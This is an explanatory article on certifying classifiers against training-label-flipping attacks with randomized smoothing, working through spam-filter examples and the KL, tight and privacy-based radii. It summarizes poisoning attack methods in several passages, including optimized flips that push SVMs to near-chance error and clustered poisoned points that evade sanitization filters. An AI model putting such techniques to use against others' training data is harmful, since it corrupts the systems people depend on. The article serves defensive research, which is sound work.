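# Randomized smoothing against label-flipping attacks, and what the certified radius means for noisy human labels

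## Flipped training labels and what a certificate promises

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers learn their sorting rule from a training set of examples that people have labelled, so anyone who can alter the labels can alter the rule. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some of the labels, but not the examples themselves, to make the trained classifier err. Randomized smoothing defends against such attacks by attaching a certificate to each prediction. The certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier would have returned the same answer even if up to r of its training labels had been different. The number r is the certified radius of that prediction.

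The standard example of label flipping is an attack on an email spam filter. Many filters learn from their users, who mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder. A spammer with accounts on the service can report legitimate mail as spam, mark spam as legitimate, and wait for the filter to retrain.

### Flips, budgets and distance

Suppose the filter learns from n messages. Each message, turned into a list of numbers, is an input $x_i$, and its label $y_i$ is 1 if a user called it spam and 0 if not. The full list of labels $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is a label assignment. A label flip changes one $y_i$ to another class and leaves $x_i$ alone. The distance between two label assignments is the number of places where they differ:

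$$d(Y, Y') = \#\{\, i : y_i \neq y'_i \,\}.$$

The assignments (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) are at distance 2 because they differ on the second and fifth messages. The flip budget is the largest number of training labels that the defender assumes an attacker can change. For the spam filter, it depends on how many accounts the spammer has and how many messages each account may report.

An attacker could plausibly get this kind of access. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of collaborative spam filtering, where anyone with an authorized account can mislabel their own mail, and an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to confirm its results. It also mentions websites that hire crowds for spam campaigns, where administrators can corrupt the data that researchers use to train detectors.

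Apart from the budget, the usual threat model places few limits on the attacker, who knows the learning algorithm, the whole training set and often the test points. This is pessimistic, but a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns these things. In the label-flipping case, the attacker cannot edit, add or delete messages. Most work also counts every flip equally against the budget, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues list among the limitations of their own study.

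### Chosen errors and chance errors

Training labels contain mistakes even when nobody attacks, and learning algorithms often cope with them well. The first attacks on support vector machines (SVMs) showed that this gives little protection against deliberate errors. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary can bend if the SVM uses a suitable kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert the learning process. As a defense, it proposed a simple correction to the matrix of similarities from which the SVM learns.

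A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated the attack as an optimization problem with a fixed limit on flips. The problem is hard because the attacker has to predict how each possible set of flips would change the classifier. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their shortcut looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits very badly but the retrained classifier fits very well. Training on these labels moves the decision boundary away from where the true labels had put it.

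On an artificial data set of 100 training points, flipping 20 labels at random barely changed the test error of an SVM with a nonlinear boundary, but flipping 20 labels chosen to do harm raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%. The 2011 repair held up against random flips in the researchers' tests but did badly against chosen ones. Flipping the labels nearest the boundary did the least harm. The researchers compare these flips to a careless labeller's errors on difficult cases.

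Random label errors push the learned boundary in different directions, so much of their effect cancels. An attacker can choose errors whose effects add up. One attack that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe draws a random plane through the data, then favours flipping positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, to rotate the boundary as far as possible. Across five real data sets, with 20% of the labels flipped, their optimized attacks brought SVMs close to 50% error, the error rate of random guessing. Random flips and simple rules based on distance from the boundary hardly reached 30%.

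The gap between random and chosen flips varies a good deal, however. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured what share of 300 training labels must change before an SVM does no better than chance. On the acoustic data set, with the curved boundary, random flips needed 22.6% and chosen flips 7.8%. On the dna data set, with a straight boundary, the figures were 43.5% and 43.2%, so choosing which labels to flip gained the attacker almost nothing. All these experiments used a few hundred training points at most. The optimized attacks are also heuristics, so experiments of this kind can't rule out a better attack that needs even fewer flips.

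### Why filtering gives no guarantee

The obvious remedy is data sanitization, which means removing or relabelling suspicious data points before training. A filter might discard points far from the centre of their class, or points that a trial model fits poorly.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to evade five such filters. The filters stopped existing attacks that ignored them, but not the new ones. By adding 3% of poisoned data, the new attacks raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. One method was to place poisoned points close together, so that a filter that looks for isolated points would not flag them. Another was to write the filter's rule into the attack as a constraint. Koh and colleagues remark that anomaly detectors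 suit anomalies that arise independently of one another, which the points in a coordinated attack do not.

These attackers insert new points of their own design, which a label flipper cannot do, so the error rates do not carry over to label flipping, but the reasoning does. Stopping every attack tried so far shows only that those attacks fail, and the next attacker will have read the filter's code. Filters also tend to learn what normal data looks like from data the attacker has already tampered with. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that with 30% poisoned data an attacker could subvert the outlier removal and push the error on a digit-recognition task to 40%. For an idealized filter that does not depend on the poisoned data, their upper bound was 7%.

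### Smoothing the test input

Randomized smoothing was first developed to defend against attackers who leave the training data alone and make tiny changes to the input at prediction time. A model can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for the eye to notice. There too, researchers proposed defences and others broke them, until researchers turned to defences with proofs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a stronger guarantee for an idea that two earlier groups had proposed.

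Take any classifier f and an input x. Add random Gaussian noise to x many times, let f classify each noisy copy, and return the class that comes up most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the leading class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change to x of Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

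can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64; at 99% to 1% it is about 1.16.

In the proof, the noisy copies of x overlap heavily with those of a slightly shifted input $x + \delta$, so a class that wins by a wide margin in one set cannot lose in the other. Cohen and colleagues work out the least favourable f consistent with the observed vote, and check that even this f keeps its majority up to distance R. They assume nothing about how f works inside, so the method extends to very large neural networks.

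Smoothing lowers accuracy because f has to classify noisy inputs. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a smoothed network with $\sigma = 0.25$ classified 67% of test images correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and guaranteed up to radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and the guarantees reached radius 3 for only 12% of images.

### Smoothing the labels

Guarantees against poisoned training data drew less attention than guarantees against altered test inputs, as *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also notes. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, extended randomized smoothing to flipped training labels by applying it to a different function. The theory covers any function that outputs a class, not only a trained classifier, so the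 smoothed function can be the whole procedure of training a model and using it to make one prediction.

Fix the n training messages and one new message to classify. The only thing left to vary is the label assignment Y. Training a filter on Y and applying it to the new message is then a single function $\phi(Y)$ that returns "spam" or "not spam". This function is the base learner. The defender now adds noise to Y instead of to the message: flip each training label independently with a flip probability q, train, predict, and repeat with fresh random flips. The smoothed classifier returns the majority prediction,

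$$g(Y) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(\phi(\tilde{Y}) = c\big),$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the randomly flipped copy of Y. The probability that the base learner returns the winning class is the vote share p.

The overlap argument applies again. If an attacker changes r labels, random copies of the attacked assignment and random copies of the original follow the same distribution at the other n − r places. At each of the r attacked places, the probability that a label comes out as 1 is q in one case and 1 − q in the other. If q is 0.4, these probabilities are 40% and 60%, and a single flip is hard to detect in the noise. If q is close to zero, the two sets of copies barely overlap, and only an extremely lopsided vote can certify anything. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a safe number of flips from p and q. Retraining a large model thousands of times for every message would be impractical, so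 they use a simple linear learner for which they can bound the vote without sampling.

### Measuring the guarantee

Each test point has its own certified radius r, and flipping up to r training labels provably cannot change the prediction at that point. The certified region is the set of all label assignments within r flips of the given one. Because distance is symmetric, the guarantee also applies when the labels have already been attacked. A defender can compute r from the attacked labels, and if the attacker changed at most r of them, the true assignment lies inside the region. The prediction is then the same as the one the smoothed classifier would have made from the true labels.

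A certified radius is a lower bound on the exact radius, which is the largest number of label flips that cannot change the prediction. For simple learners, counting gives the exact radius. Suppose an unsmoothed filter gives a new message the majority label of the 101 most similar training messages, and all 101 are labeled "spam". Flipping 50 of those labels leaves 51 spam labels, so the prediction stays the same, but flipping one more changes it. The exact radius is therefore 50. A filter that copies the label of the single most similar message has an exact radius of 0.

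Certified accuracy at r is the usual summary for a whole test set. It is the share of test points that the smoothed classifier both classifies correctly and certifies against r flips. Clean accuracy is the same classifier's test accuracy when nobody has attacked the labels. Suppose the filter gets three of four test messages right, with certified radii of 60, 12 and 0, and gets the fourth wrong, with a radius of 40. The misclassified message doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any r, despite its large radius. Clean accuracy is therefore 75%, and certified accuracy is 50% at 10 flips and 25% at 50 flips.

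Older certificates against poisoning covered average test error rather than individual predictions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang bounded the average error that any attack within a budget could cause at 7% and 10% on two data sets. Their bounds are approximate and assume that the training and test data are closely similar and that removing outliers barely affects the clean data. Even where these assumptions hold, a 7% bound allows seven errors in every hundred predictions and does not identify them, so a spammer who cares about one message could still get it through. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of deciding who receives a loan or parole, where a guarantee for the population is of little use to the person affected by an error.

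Their certificates hold for each test point separately, even if the attacker chooses a different set of flips for each one. Certified accuracy at r is therefore a lower bound on test-set accuracy after any single attack with r flips. The actual accuracy may be much higher, because a real attacker has to commit to one poisoned training set, and flips that ruin one prediction may not affect another. A bound on average error, by contrast, does not guarantee any particular prediction.

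The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, and neither its radius nor its region depends on whether that prediction is correct. If the filter would have misclassified the message even with perfect training labels, the certificate guarantees that misclassification. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer whatever its training labels were. No number of flips can change its predictions, so its radius is infinite. It scores 50% certified accuracy at every r on a test set split evenly between two classes, and 10% on one with ten equally common classes. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this score as a reference line, alongside the clean accuracy of each smoothed classifier.

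## How the vote share becomes a certified number of flips

The certified radius of a prediction depends on the flip probability q and the vote share p. Rosenfeld and colleagues convert these into a number of flips with a short formula. A slower calculation certifies more flips from the same vote share, and a third method comes from privacy research. An invented example, with figures calculated from the formulas, shows how much their results can differ.

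Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 training messages, all labelled spam (1) by users. The base learner ignores their content and returns the majority label, breaking ties with a coin toss. The 500th flip produces a tie, so the exact radius is 499. Smoothing leaves it at 499, because as long as the attacker has changed fewer than half of the labels, randomly flipped copies are still more likely to have a spam majority than a non-spam one.

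Now let the defender flip each label with probability 0.4. On average 400 labels become 0, and the base learner can only go wrong if at least 500 do. The Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the chance that a sum of independent random quantities strays far from its average, gives

$$1 - p \;\le\; \big(4q(1-q)\big)^{n/2} = 0.96^{500} \approx e^{-20.4},$$

or about 1.4 in a billion. The vote share is therefore at least 1 − e^−20.4. A lower limit on p is enough, because all three radii grow with p, though finding a good one for a real learner takes more work.

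### The distance between two sets of noisy labels

Let Y be the original label assignment and Y′ an assignment that differs from it in r places. Write μ for the distribution of randomly flipped copies of Y, and ρ for the distribution of randomly flipped copies of Y′. The overlap argument needs a measure of how different μ and ρ are, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_{Z} \rho(Z) \log \frac{\rho(Z)}{\mu(Z)}.$$

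The sum runs over all possible noisy assignments Z, and the logarithm is natural. The fraction is the likelihood ratio of Z, which is how many times more probable the attack makes Z. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the noisy copies of the attacked labels. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The defender flips each label independently, so the divergence is a sum with one term per label. The n − r labels that the attacker left alone contribute nothing. At an attacked place, ρ gives probability 1 − q to the attacker's label and q to the original one, and μ does the reverse. That place contributes

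$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} + q\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

and r attacked places contribute r times as much:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \mu) = r\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Each attacked label adds about 1.76 at q = 0.1 and about 0.081 at q = 0.4. The contribution falls to zero as q approaches one half, because a label that the defender flips half the time gives no information about its original value.

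### How much divergence a majority can absorb

By the data-processing inequality, putting two distributions through the same procedure, such as the base learner, cannot increase the divergence between them. So if the vote share of "spam" is p before the attack and p′ after it, the divergence between the Bernoulli distributions with parameters p and p′ is at most KL(ρ‖μ).

To change the majority, the attacker has to bring p′ down to one half or below. The cheapest way to do that, in divergence, is to stop at exactly one half, which costs

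$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

The majority does not change as long as KL(ρ‖μ) is smaller than this value. This condition is a special case of a theorem that Dvijotham, Hayes and others proved for smoothing test inputs in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020). The theorem is not specific to inputs or labels, and *CRFL* (2021) uses the same framework for noise added to a model's parameters.

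Rosenfeld and colleagues put the two results together and solve for r:

$$r \;<\; \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this. In the example, (20.41 − 1.39) / 0.162 = 117.3, so the formula certifies 117 flips, while the true number is 499.

Few real votes are that one-sided. At the same q, a vote share of 90% certifies 6 flips and a vote share of 99% certifies 19. The formula does not include the size of the training set, so a 90% vote certifies 6 flips whether there are a thousand labels or a million. A larger training set helps only if it makes the vote more lopsided.

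### More than two classes

With K classes, the defender changes a label with probability q and picks the new class at random from the other K − 1. Each wrong class then has probability q/(K − 1). At an attacked place, μ and ρ disagree only about the original class and the attacker's class, and the other K − 2 classes cancel. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain

$$r \;<\; \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2\left(1-\frac{Kq}{K-1}\right)\log\frac{(1-q)(K-1)}{q}},$$

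which is the earlier formula when K = 2.

The same q hides an attack much less well when there are more classes. At q = 0.4 with ten classes, each attacked label adds about 1.45 to the divergence, roughly 18 times as much as with two. A random flip lands on the attacker's chosen class only one time in nine, so a label showing that class is strong evidence of tampering. A 99% vote certifies 19 flips with two classes but only one with ten. To certify a comparable radius with ten classes (17 flips for a 99% vote), the defender would have to raise q to 0.8 and train on labels that are wrong four times in five.

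The K-class formula is also stricter than necessary. It requires the winning class to keep over half the vote, but with ten classes a winner can hold 45% and still be far ahead of every other class. Lee, Yuan and colleagues also use the 50% threshold in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They call it a reasonable sufficient condition and point out that a tight guarantee would need the strongest rival's share, which is statistically hard to determine when the defender has to estimate every class's share from samples.

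Where a defender does have an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's share, the general theorem can use it. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate that theorem as a small optimization problem. Solving it for KL divergence, with $p_A$ for the winner's share, gives the condition

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu) < -\log\Big(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big).$$

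With two classes, $p_B$ is 1 − p, so the right-hand side becomes the expression used above. If the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up has 5%, the limit is 0.22. With ten classes and q = 0.8, this limit certifies two flips, while the simpler formula certifies none.

### The tight bound

The KL radius must hold for every pair of distributions with a given divergence, including pairs that no label-flipping attack could produce. But the defender knows μ and ρ exactly and can use that knowledge. Lee and colleagues developed this method for altered test inputs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues apply it to labels.

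Like the proof for Gaussian noise, the method considers the worst-case base learner that fits the observed vote. Before the attack, this learner may answer wrongly on a set of noisy assignments with total probability at most 1 − p. The worst such set contains the assignments whose probability the attack increases by the largest factor. The defender therefore ranks all noisy assignments by their likelihood ratio and adds them to the set, highest first, until its total probability reaches 1 − p. If the set has probability below one half under ρ, no learner with that vote share can lose its majority. The ranking step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to test which of two distributions produced some data.

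Ranking 2^1000 assignments sounds hopeless, but for binary labels the likelihood ratio depends only on how many of the r attacked labels come out as the attacker wanted. That leaves r + 1 groups. Take two attacked labels in the spam example, with q = 0.4:

| Attacked labels that read "not spam" | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 9/4 |
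| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4/9 |

To lose the majority after the attack, the learner must be wrong with probability 0.5. It reaches 0.5 with the least error before the attack if it is wrong on the whole first row, which contributes 0.36, and on enough of the second row to contribute the other 0.14. Before the attack, those assignments had probability 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30. A vote share above 70% therefore means that two flips cannot change the prediction. The KL formula requires 76.3% to certify the same two flips.

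For larger r a normal approximation shows how the radius behaves. The number of attacked labels that read "not spam" averages rq before the attack and r(1 − q) after it, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{rq(1-q)}$ in both cases. The majority is safe while the gap between these averages, in standard deviations, is smaller than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so

$$r \;\approx\; \frac{q(1-q)}{(1-2q)^2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2.$$

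This formula resembles the one Cohen and colleagues derived for Gaussian noise, with the number of flips in place of a squared distance. In the 1,000-label example, it gives 212 flips. Summing the exact binomial probabilities gives 218, while the KL bound gives 117. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that at q = 0.4 the tight bound generally certifies about twice as many flips as the KL bound for a given vote share.

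"Tight" means that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. At 219 flips, one can construct a learner that breaks the guarantee. It uses only 219 of the 1,000 labels and predicts "not spam" when at least 132 of them are 0, and occasionally when exactly 131 are. Before the attack, about 88 of them are 0 and the learner errs roughly once in a billion votes, which is consistent with the observed vote share. After an attacker flips those 219 labels, about 131 of them are 0 and it errs half the time. The majority learner in the example gives all 1,000 labels equal weight, but the vote share alone isn't enough to tell the two learners apart.

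That accounts for most of the gap between 218 and 499. The rest comes from the Chernoff bound, which overstates the chance of a wrong vote by a factor of about 16. Using the exact binomial probability, 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹, raises the tight bound to about 250, which is still only half of the true radius.

Lee and colleagues measured a similar gap on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with an attacker who flips black and white pixels. They tried every possible change of one or two pixels. For one pixel, 95.4% of test images were classified correctly under every change, while the tight bound certified 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The researchers call their certificate reasonably tight for one pixel but too pessimistic for two, which they expect of any certificate that has to hold for all classifiers. Closing the gap requires assumptions about the learner. They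 close it for a restricted kind of decision tree, where they can compute the worst attack exactly.

The probabilities in this calculation can be too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Lee and colleagues warn that working with logarithms instead introduces uncontrollable errors, which would invalidate the proof, so they use exact arithmetic on very large integers. For full-size colour photographs, the calculation took about four days for each combination of radius and noise level; for the digits, it took less than a second. The result is a table of the vote share that each radius requires. The table doesn't depend on the learner or the test point, so a defender can compute it once and reuse it.

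### The same flips as a privacy mechanism

Survey researchers have long used random flipping to protect people who answer sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each respondent secretly gives the false answer with probability q. Anyone who said yes can plausibly deny that the answer was true, and the researchers, who know q, can still estimate how many true answers are yes. This technique is called randomized response, and a defender who flips training labels at random applies it to the labels.

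Differential privacy makes this kind of deniability precise. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. When the defender flips labels with probability q, changing one label multiplies the probability of a noisy assignment by at most (1 − q)/q, so

$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

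At q = 0.4 this is 0.41. Training a model on the noisy labels cannot weaken the guarantee, for a similar reason that it cannot increase a divergence. The protection covers only the labels, not the messages. It also applies only to a single noisy copy, since anyone with thousands of independent copies could average out the flips.

Privacy guarantees extend from one record to several, a property called group privacy. If r labels change, the factor is at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$. The base learner errs with probability 1 − p before the attack, so after it the probability of an error is at most $e^{r\varepsilon}(1-p)$. The majority is safe while this stays below one half:

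$$r \;<\; \frac{\log\frac{1}{2(1-p)}}{\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

In the example, this is 19.7 divided by 0.405, or 48 flips, which is less than half the KL radius. The first certificates for smoothed test inputs also came from differential privacy, and Rose and Oprea describe them as sound but loose.

The privacy bound is loose because it applies the factor $e^{r\varepsilon}$ to every noisy assignment. That factor is the likelihood ratio when all r attacked labels come out as the attacker wanted, which happens about twice in a hundred billion draws with 48 attacked labels and q = 0.4. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio, and at q = 0.4 this average is a fifth of the maximum.

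A slightly richer notion of privacy removes the slack. For any number β, let $H_r(\beta)$ be the largest amount by which the attacked probability of a set can exceed β times its original probability:

$$H_r(\beta) = \max_A \,\big[\rho(A) - \beta\,\mu(A)\big].$$

After the attack, the share of wrong votes is at most $\beta(1-p) + H_r(\beta)$. Group privacy chooses $\beta$ large enough that $H_r(\beta)$ is zero, while choosing the $\beta$ that minimizes the bound gives the tight bound. The privacy radius can therefore never exceed the tight radius, though it may exceed the KL radius. Rose and Oprea build their framework on the quantities $H_r(\beta)$, which are called hockey-stick divergences, and note that differential privacy researchers call the same curve the privacy profile.

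### What the flip probability does

Raising q brings μ and ρ closer together, so each attacked label can shift the vote less. It also makes the training labels noisier, so the base learner errs more often and the vote is closer. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat q as a setting to tune for the largest radius. In the 1,000-label example, the two effects combine as follows.

| Flip probability q | Upper limit on 1 − p | KL divergence per flip | KL radius | Tight radius | Privacy radius |
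|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | e^−20.4 | 0.081 | 117 | 218 | 48 |
| 0.1 | e^−511 | 1.76 | 144 | 288 | 232 |
| 0.0001 | e^−3912 | 9.21 | 212 | 424 | 424 |

Between the first row and the last, the divergence per flip grows by a factor of about 114, but the exponent in the limit on wrong votes grows by a factor of about 192, so all three radii increase. With hardly any noise, the base learner fails only if the defender's random flips hit 500 labels at once, which is so unlikely that the certificate can cover many attacked labels.

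The privacy radius is the smallest of the three radii at q = 0.4, but for lopsided votes it overtakes the KL radius once q falls below about a quarter. At q = 0.0001 it equals the tight radius. At this q, the defender rarely flips back any of 424 attacked labels, so they nearly always all come out as the attacker wanted, which is the worst case that the privacy argument assumes. The KL radius is still about half the tight radius. As q approaches zero, the KL radius climbs towards 250 and the tight radius towards 499, but extremely slowly. With the Chernoff limit, q would have to be about 10⁻³⁰¹ for the tight radius to reach 499.

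At the other end, too much noise makes the Chernoff bound too loose to certify any flips. At q = 0.49, the bound on wrong votes is 82%, although the true vote share is still about 74%.

A defender needs a larger q when sampling limits the vote share they can claim. The small values of q do better here because the vote share is calculated, which gives failure probabilities like e^−3912 that no experiment could measure. Lee and colleagues estimate vote shares for their neural networks from 100,000 random draws at a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, a defender could claim a vote share of at most about 99.993%. By the KL formula, that certifies about 50 flips at q = 0.4, two at q = 0.1 and none at q = 0.0001.

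Choosing q also cannot produce robustness that the base learner lacks. For example, a filter that copies the label of the most similar message has an exact radius of 0. Its vote share is exactly 1 − q, because it errs whenever the defender flips that label. Certifying one flip with the tight bound requires a vote share above 1 − q/(2(1 − q)), which is 67% at q = 0.4 and 94% at q = 0.1. The filter reaches only 60% and 90%, and it falls short at every q below one half.

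## Computing the vote without sampling

The certified radius follows from q and the vote share p, but p is an average over all 2ⁿ possible patterns of random label flips. Estimating p from N retrainings is slow and limits the radius, no matter how robust the learner is. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by choosing a learner whose vote they can bound with algebra.

### What N retrainings can prove

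Suppose all N votes agree. If the true vote share were p, this would happen with probability $p^N$. At 99.9% confidence the defender can rule out every p for which $p^N$ is below 0.001, which leaves

$$p \;\ge\; 0.001^{1/N}.$$

This is the unanimous case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard way to turn a count of votes into a lower limit on a probability. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives the general formula for smoothed image fingerprints. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the same method against backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input.

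The table shows the most that a defender could certify with the KL formula, two classes and q = 0.4.

| Retrainings, all in agreement | Upper limit on 1 − p | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 0.000069 | 50 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000069 | 107 |

Each tenfold increase in retrainings adds about 14 flips to the certified radius, so certifying 200 flips would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ retrainings. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the tight bound certifies roughly 90 flips instead of 50, but its radius also grows only with the logarithm of N. The problem is even worse when q is small. At q = 0.0001, certifying a single flip would take nearly three billion unanimous retrainings. The 1,000-label spam filter from the previous section withstands 499 flips, but no feasible number of retrainings could certify a radius close to that.

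Smoothed test inputs have a similar limit. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of samples needed to certify a radius of 4σ at about 100,000, also at 99.9% confidence. Each of those samples is one pass through a trained network, whereas smoothing over training labels requires a whole training run per sample. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, calls this "wildly intractable". Rose and Oprea do retrain, using 10,000 models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They list the computation required among the limitations of their method.

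A sampled certificate can also be wrong by chance. A defender who certifies 10,000 predictions, each at 99.9% confidence, should allow for about ten invalid certificates.

### Training as a weighted sum

The base learner of Rosenfeld and colleagues is ridge regression on fixed features. A feature map h turns each input into a list of k numbers, and the lists for the n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X. Ridge regression looks for coefficients β that make Xβ close to the 0/1 labels Y, with a penalty λ on large coefficients:

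$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

The learner gives a new input x the score $h(x)^\top\hat\beta$ and predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. Without the penalty, fitting a line to zeros and ones is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, an old classification method that works well in practice.

The labels enter this calculation only once, as a factor, so the same score can be written as

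$$h(x)^\top\hat\beta = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, y_i, \qquad \alpha = X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} h(x).$$

Each training example has a weight $\alpha_i$ that depends on the inputs, not the labels. The score is the total weight of the examples labelled 1. If three training messages have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are labelled 1 (spam), the score is 0.8 and the prediction is spam. If the first label flips, the score drops to 0.3 and the prediction changes.

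Retraining on a new set of labels now means adding up n numbers again, so sampling takes little compute. But the limit in the table still applies. To avoid it, the defender has to bound the probability of a wrong vote directly.

### From the weights to the radius

Take a prediction of class 1. A noisy copy of the labels votes against it when the noisy score $S = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde y_i$ falls below one half. For any positive number t, the quantity $e^{t(1/2 - S)}$ is at least 1 whenever S is at most one half, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability of a wrong vote. Because the defender flips the labels independently, the average splits into a product with one factor per label. Its logarithm is

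$$\psi(t) = \frac{t}{2} + \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\log\big(q+(1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}\big) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\log\big((1-q)+q\,e^{-t\alpha_i}\big).$$

The probability of a wrong vote is at most $e^{\psi(t)}$ for every positive $t$, so the defender chooses the $t$ that minimizes this bound. This is the Chernoff bound again, except that each label can have its own weight. Giving all 1,000 spam labels a weight of 0.001 reproduces the bound of $e^{-20.4}$ from the previous section.

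The curve ψ is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Newton's method finds it by using the slope and curvature at the current t to choose a better one. The bound holds at every positive t, so an imprecise answer makes the radius smaller but leaves the proof valid.

One search over all t works whichever class wins, because negative values of t give the corresponding bound on votes for class 1. At t = 0 the slope of ψ is one half minus the average noisy score. If that average is above one half, the minimum is at a positive t and the algorithm predicts class 1; if it is below, the minimum is at a negative t and the algorithm predicts class 0. The algorithm then sets p to 1 minus the bound, substitutes p into the KL formula and rounds the result down to get r.

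The weights add up to the score the model would give if every training label were 1. When this total is 1, random flips move the average score towards one half but never past it, so q does not affect the prediction. This may explain why, in the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, varying q among small values hardly changed clean accuracy but had a large effect on certified accuracy.

The procedure uses no random numbers, so the same labels always produce the same certificate, which has no sampling error.

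### More than two classes

With K classes, the learner computes one score per class from the same weights and predicts the class with the highest score. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the classes in pairs. For classes a and b, a training example adds its weight to a's score minus b's score if its noisy label is a, subtracts its weight if the label is b, and adds nothing otherwise. The Chernoff bound on the chance that b's score exceeds a's is again a convex function of one variable.

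Ten classes give 45 such problems per test point. For each class, the algorithm finds the worst bound against any rival, then predicts the class whose worst bound is smallest.

A class can win every pairwise contest and still lose the vote. Suppose class A comes first in 30% of the noisy copies and second in all the others, while B and C each come first in 35%. A beats each rival 65% of the time but has the fewest first places. A defender who wants a certificate for the ordinary vote can add up the winner's bounds against all its rivals and use the sum as the limit on 1 − p. At the noise levels used for CIFAR-10, between 1.2% and 10%, this reduces the certified radius by at most one flip.

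The radius formula must also be the one for K classes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) restates the pairwise rule but gives the two-class formula beside it. With ten classes and q = 0.1, that formula would overstate radii by a factor of about 2.2.

### Cost, radius 0 and very small numbers

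The matrix $X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is the same for every test point, so the defender computes it once. Each prediction then needs the n weights and a few Newton steps, each a sum over n labels, so the computation grows linearly with the size of the training set. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 128 features, finding the weights takes 6.4 million multiplications per test image, compared with 1,280 for an ordinary ridge classifier. This is still little work for a computer. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw no discernible difference in time between this method and classifying with a neural network on most of their data sets, and they ran the calculations in parallel on the larger ones.

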